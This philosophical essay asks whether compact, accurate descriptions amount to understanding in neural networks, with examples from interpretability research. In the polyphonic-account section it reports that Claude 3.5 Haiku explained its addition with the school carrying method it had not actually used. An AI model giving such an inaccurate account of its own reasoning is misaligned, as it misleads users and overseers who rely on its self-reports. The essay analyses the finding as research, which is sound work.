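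For example, suppose that the ground and the animal always agreed in training, and that the background and shape rules each assign 95% probability to their answers. The training labels then favour neither rule, but the learner prefers the background rule because it is 180 bits shorter. Each labelled picture of a cow on sand or a camel on grass favours the shape rule by $\log_2(0.95/0.05)$, or about 4.25 bits, so 43 of these pictures are enough to reverse the preference. A network whose weights stay fixed after training cannot make this correction, however many of these pictures it is given.

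## Whether a short and accurate description amounts to understanding

Some philosophers think that a network understands its task if it has found a hypothesis that is short, accurate and free of shortcuts, because being able to work something out from a few principles seems very different from reciting it. Critics reply that a zip program also makes descriptions shorter, yet doesn't seem to understand anything.

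### A kernel from which the rest can be rebuilt

Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, argues for the view with an example from teaching logic. Students who have just crammed for an exam may be able to recite more facts about first-order logic than their teacher can, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps. The teacher has not memorised the derivation, but can rebuild it fairly easily from a small store of basic facts, rules and rules of thumb, which Wilkenfeld calls a kernel. On this account, having a kernel and being able to rebuild the rest from it is understanding itself, not just a result of it.

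A fellow student of Wilkenfeld's once memorised an entire proof that a logical system is sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If he had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been lost, whereas an experienced logician could have filled the gap. The logician also depends on memory, and would get stuck without the rules of the system, but can produce far more from what they remember.

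Under Wilkenfeld's comparative definition, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from an accurate representation with a shorter description. That person must also have some idea of which information is relevant. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter, for example, knows that her father came home late because a meeting ran long. His wife knows this and can also work out what might have delayed the meeting and how he probably felt about it, so she understands his lateness better.

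This account supports a preference for compact representations, but it does not require anyone to have the shortest possible kernel. It also does not settle some comparisons, such as the one between the 20-bit background rule and the longer but more accurate shape rule.

Wilkenfeld considers the objection that some compression doesn't improve understanding. Someone could remember a quick rule for a run of similar symbols in a proof and memorise the rest by brute force. Wilkenfeld replies that the account concerns people, who could rarely store a proof like that, and that the kinds of compression people do find useful generally improve their understanding. This reply is reasonable for people but doesn't help with networks, because Wilkenfeld accepts that a pattern of symbols is a fine way for a computer to encode a proof. An account of understanding in networks therefore needs another way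 to distinguish a kernel from an abbreviation.

### What a zip file compresses

*Why We Care About Understanding* (September 2026) suggests that whether a short description amounts to understanding depends on what the compression captures. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for two decades, and Johannes Kepler condensed the records into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by abbreviating recurring words. That shorthand would be useful for other texts in the same notation, but it could not predict where Venus will be next month, as Kepler's laws can.

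According to the paper, understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts are connected, one that makes the domain easier to predict. Its data then becomes easier to compress, because what can be predicted doesn't have to be stored. The paper therefore calls compression the "representational shadow" of understanding rather than understanding itself.

A zip program is the obvious counterexample to any close link between compression and understanding, because it can shorten a detective novel without working out who committed the murder. According to the paper, the program still detects real patterns, such as repeated strings and characters that occur more often than others. In 2024 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues even used an ordinary file compressor as a crude predictor to generate new data, though the results were noisy. A zip program detects patterns in the text but not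 the events of the story. On this view, compression always reflects some structure, and we have to ask which structure it reflects in each case.

This is a good answer to the objection, but it implies that the length of a description is not enough to show whether a system understands. Two programs could compress the same novel by the same number of bits, one by using patterns in the plot and the other by using patterns in the spelling.

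Which structure matters depends on the task. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where $A \uparrow B$ means "not both $A$ and $B$". But "$A$ or $B$" then becomes

$$(A \uparrow A) \uparrow (B \uparrow B),$$

and most other statements become longer still. For everyday reasoning, what one saves on the list of symbols is lost in using them. For someone studying logic itself, on the other hand, it is a real discovery that one symbol is enough.

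The paper's definition also allows for degrees. Understanding is deeper if the model is more compressed, more accurate or applicable to a wider range of data. A wider range favours the shape rule. Suppose that half of 1,000 animal pictures come from a zoo where the ground has nothing to do with the animal. The background rule then makes about 275 errors, and the rule and its list of errors take about 873 bits. If the shape rule still makes only ten errors, the rule and its list take 288 bits. This result depends on the range of data, so someone still has to decide how wide that range should be.

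An opposite objection is that some understanding seems to resist compression. A wise judge or a chess grandmaster may be unable to state the principles behind a decision. The paper argues that such people still have compressed models, because they do not store every past case and can deal with new ones. This is plausible, but if success with new cases always counts as evidence of compression, it is hard to see what could count against the theory.

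The paper's most important claim for the definition is that people's drive towards a few elegant principles is largely social. Limited memory favours models that are not too complicated, but people also have to show others that they can be trusted and teach what they know, which favours very short theories. A network trained only to predict has to do neither, so we should expect what the paper calls opaque understanding, in which a vast, unreadable model predicts very well. If that is right, requiring a network to find the shortest accurate hypothesis holds it to a standard that comes from human conversation and teaching.

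### Zipping a network's weights

Many researchers who study the inside of neural networks expect that a better explanation of a network would also be a shorter description of it. *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, an online post, discusses a question from a user called jake_mendel, who asked why zipping the weights doesn't count as understanding the network if understanding is compression. The zip file is probably shorter than anything researchers can produce with their current explanations, but it doesn't explain how the network works.

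One participant in the discussion suspects that the zip program succeeds for mundane reasons. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, and the usual way of storing numbers wastes space on such values. Zipping random numbers with the same distribution would test this, since they should shrink about as much if the suspicion is right. DeMoss and colleagues found that the compressed size of raw weights hardly changed during training, which is consistent with this explanation.

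Another participant objects that a zip program treats the weights as a list, whereas researchers want to understand the function that the weights compute. For example, four weights may together rotate a point by a fixed angle. The weights take 128 bits as 32-bit numbers, but the angle takes only nine bits if it is a whole number of degrees. A zip program can't find this shorter description because it doesn't use the weights to compute anything.

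The post proposes local decodability as an extra requirement for understanding a system. We should be able to answer a question about one part of the system without unpacking the whole description. Standard zip files don't allow this, because later parts refer back to earlier ones. Compressing the data in small independent blocks would allow it and make the file somewhat longer, but the file would explain no more than before, so local decodability may be necessary for a useful explanation but isn't enough.

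A short description can be of little use if getting answers from it takes a great deal of computation. The training data, the network's design and the training program together determine the finished network, but it takes a lot of computation to get from them to any particular answer. Similarly, the equation for a moving system may fit on one line even when its solutions are very hard to calculate. Counting the bits in a description ignores this computation. A small compressed file proves that a short description of the network exists, but not that the network or any person uses it.

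### Freeborn's further conditions

For Freeborn, compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. A network that relies on a shortcut has compressed its training data, but by using features that merely happen to go with the label. Freeborn therefore requires more. A system understands a property of something, such as which animal a picture shows, to the extent that it meets these conditions:

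- It contains an internal model that is adequate for predicting the property.
- The model tracks real regularities and does not just store examples.
- Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the model to the thing it is about.
- The system can use the model to derive its own predictions.

For a network that classifies animals, the bridge principles include the steps that turn a photograph into numbers and the rule that turns the network's output into the word "cow". They have to be fixed before the system is used and run automatically. Otherwise an observer could choose a flattering interpretation of the output afterwards and credit the system with understanding it doesn't have.

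To test whether a system tracks a real regularity, Freeborn proposes changing features of a situation that are irrelevant to the property. If $\hat p(\omega)$ is the system's prediction in situation $\omega$, and $\pi$ is any such change, then

$$\hat p(\omega) \approx \hat p(\pi(\omega))$$

should hold throughout the intended domain. The background rule fails this test when someone digitally moves a cow from grass to sand, however short and accurate the rule is on ordinary pictures.

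This corrects the most serious fault of the definition based on the shortest accurate hypothesis, but someone must decide which changes are irrelevant. Freeborn accepts that the answer depends on one's interests.

Freeborn's best example of an internal model is a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A second network could recover the state of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of about 2%. The researchers then altered this activity so that it represented a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to ones that would be legal on the altered board, even when that board could never occur in a real game. This intervention shows that the model was using a representation of the board, which high accuracy alone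 would not have shown.

Freeborn's own experiment with Brahe's observations of Mars shows how much the bridge principles matter. One system learned the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. Another had to calculate it from an elliptical orbit, and learned only the orbit's parameters. It learned an eccentricity of 0.096 (the modern value is about 0.093) and a period of 687.05 days, which is nearly exact. But, as Freeborn acknowledges, this system was built to assume that planets follow ellipses round the Sun. The learned part is very short because the designer supplied the rest. Anyone who measures a network's complexity has to decide whether to count the parts that people built.

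### Why networks may understand in fragments

Freeborn thinks that deep networks often meet these conditions, but in a patchy way. According to the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, a network typically captures many real but local regularities without organising them under a few general principles. There are three reasons to expect this. A flexible network can fit its data with many different patchworks of local rules. Training improves the network in small steps, so it tends to find rules that work locally before it finds a unified rule. Once the error is low, there is little pressure to reorganise the local rules.

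Arithmetic in language models is one of Freeborn's examples. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that the models they studied did arithmetic with what the researchers called a bag of heuristics, many small rules that each apply to a limited range of numbers. The models did not memorise sums or follow a general method.

Whether a network uses a single rule or a patchwork of heuristics affects what we can infer from a test. Getting $12 + 35$ right is some evidence that the network will also get $712 + 935$ right if one rule governs all additions, but almost none if separate heuristics handle small and large numbers. Freeborn calls theories whose parts do not support each other in this way "monstrous", a term borrowed from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis.

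The hypothesis is plausible, but Freeborn states it as a tendency, which makes it hard to refute. Grokking fits it well, at least in networks whose training penalises large weights. But Song and Ye found that some small networks learn the general rule without first memorising their examples, so training does not always reach the piecemeal solution first. Freeborn doesn't take fragmentation as a reason to deny that networks understand. Most human understanding, such as knowing how to catch a ball, is probably piecemeal too.

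### Concepts, facts and principles

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the mechanisms that researchers have found inside language models. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, they distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of internal structure.

Conceptual understanding depends on features, which are patterns of activity that represent one thing under many descriptions. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses were all to the bridge itself. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which shows that the feature influenced what the model wrote.

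State-of-the-world understanding depends on connections between features, such as the connection between Michael Jordan and basketball. Principled understanding, the highest level, arises when a compact circuit replaces memorised facts, as happens when a network groks modular addition.

Compression suits principled understanding much better than it suits facts. No general rule yields the year the Golden Gate Bridge opened, so a model has to store it. Suppose that 8% of a test consists of unrelated facts like this one, and that a general method answers everything else. With a generalisation threshold of 90%, the shortest hypothesis that passes leaves out all the facts. The definition would then rank a model that had learned none of them above one that had learned them all. A doctor who knew the principles of medicine but none of the facts would not understand a patient's illness very well,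 which counts against the possible defence that isolated facts are a matter of knowledge, not understanding.

Beckmann and Queloz also stress that the higher levels do not replace the lower ones. A model can have a general circuit for a task and still use cruder heuristics for it.

### Several mechanisms behind one answer

The same two philosophers, Queloz and Beckmann, build on this in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (September 2026). "Polyphonic" is a musical term for several independent voices sounding together. They argue that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer a language model gives, and that these mechanisms may support one another, duplicate one another or conflict.

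Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two pathways to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out that the last digit is 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. Neither pathway could give the answer alone, but together they give the exact sum whenever the estimate is off by less than five. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, with carrying, which it had not used.

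For Queloz and Beckmann, understanding depends on whether an answer comes from sound circuitry, meaning mechanisms that match the structure of the subject closely enough to give reliable answers when they are in control. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if the case activates sound circuitry, the model applies that circuitry correctly, and the circuitry determines the output. The definition does not include brevity. It gives understanding a depth, which depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is, and a hold, which depends on how reliably the circuitry controls what the model does.

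In their clearest positive example, researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked which other symptom to check for, and it suggested disturbed vision. Tracing the model's activity showed that the symptoms first activated a representation of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, so the model was not only associating the words of the question with the answer. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model suggested checking appetite instead, which is relevant to the main alternative diagnosis.

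A model can contain sound circuitry and still give wrong answers. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. Nearly all its turns were legal, but some implied streets that could not exist, and it performed much worse when the researchers forced detours. They concluded that the model had not recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later found an accurate map in the model's internal activity. They traced the errors to the mechanism that locates the taxi on the map, which becomes unreliable on unusual trips. A model can also reach right answers through unsound circuitry, as the film-review model did when it relied on actors' names.

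Queloz and Beckmann object to Freeborn's word "fractured" because it suggests a unity that has been lost. Overlapping mechanisms can make a model more robust. When researchers switch off one component of GPT-2, others sometimes take over its function. Freeborn could reply that heuristics that each cover a small range of numbers are not backups for one another, and that a gap between them is a real defect. Both papers cite the study of arithmetic by Nikankin and colleagues, so the disagreement is partly about which word to use. It is also partly testable, because researchers can switch off one mechanism to see whether the others compensate, and look for inputs that none of them covers.

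The polyphonic account is the most useful of these for deciding whether to trust a particular answer, but the hardest to apply. Its detailed evidence comes mostly from models that are small or old by current standards, and the methods for tracing their activity give only approximate results. Judging whether a model's circuitry is sound also requires an independent idea of how the subject works, which a doctor who consults a model about a baffling case may not have.

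### Whether such a network has one hypothesis

A network can have a single hypothesis even if many mechanisms contribute to its answers, because a hypothesis is, strictly speaking, a function from inputs to outputs. A network with fixed weights that always gives its highest-scoring answer computes exactly one function. If it adds by combining an estimate of the sum with the last digit, and the result is always right, its function is addition, and the shortest program for addition is the same length whatever happens inside the network. A polyphonic network can therefore satisfy the definition, provided that we measure the complexity of the function.

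The result can change if we estimate complexity from the weights. Suppose a network contains two differently built circuits for the shape rule, one of 200 bits and one of 250, and either would be enough on its own. A compressed file of the weights may have to describe both, which takes about 450 bits, although 200 bits are enough to describe the function. The network would then seem to understand less because it contains a redundant circuit.

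Mechanisms that follow different rules cause a harder problem. Suppose the animal's outline is hidden in 2% of pictures and the shape rule guesses on these, which accounts for its 1% error rate. Another network uses the outline when it is visible and the ground when it is not. If the ground gives the right answer for 95% of the hidden animals, this network's error rate is 0.1%. Its combined rule takes perhaps 230 bits to describe.

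With a threshold of 99.5%, the combined rule is the shortest of the three that passes, so the network counts as understanding the task under this definition, even though one answer in fifty depends on the ground. With a threshold of 97%, the shape rule also passes and is shorter, so the network fails. A user can't learn from either verdict whether the answer to a particular picture came from the outline or the ground, which is the question at issue in the polyphonic account. The combined rule does specify when the network uses the ground, as a defender of the definition can reply, but the user would have to know the rule itself and can't work it out from its length and accuracy.

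The best defence of the definition is that mechanisms make no difference if two networks compute the same function. Networks that agree on every possible input will succeed and fail together in any new environment, so it is hard to see why only one of them should count as understanding. On this view, researchers look inside a network because they cannot test every input, and what they find is evidence about which function it computes. Queloz and Beckmann could answer that developers modify their models. If developers retrain two such networks or switch off one component in each, the network with sound and separate mechanisms may keep working when the other fails.

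Language models raise a further difficulty because they do many tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by one method but describes another when it explains addition, so a definition that assigns one hypothesis to each task could credit it with understanding both. The definition would not capture the fact that the explanation is false as an account of how the model adds. We usually expect people who can explain a method to be able to use it, and vice versa. Queloz and Beckmann argue that we cannot assume this for language models, and that each ability needs its own test.

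On their account, it is also riskier to infer a network's hypothesis from its behaviour. A researcher who saw only Claude's correct sums, and assumed it used the simplest method that would explain them, would probably guess the school method. This guess would predict the sums correctly but misdescribe how the model reaches them, so it might not predict the model's mistakes well. Looking inside the network does not remove the risk entirely. A researcher who finds one sound circuit may wrongly conclude that the model lacks understanding whenever that circuit is inactive, although another circuit may be doing the same work. A researcher who finds only the rough estimate of 92 may dismiss it as a crude trick and miss the pathway that supplies the last digit.
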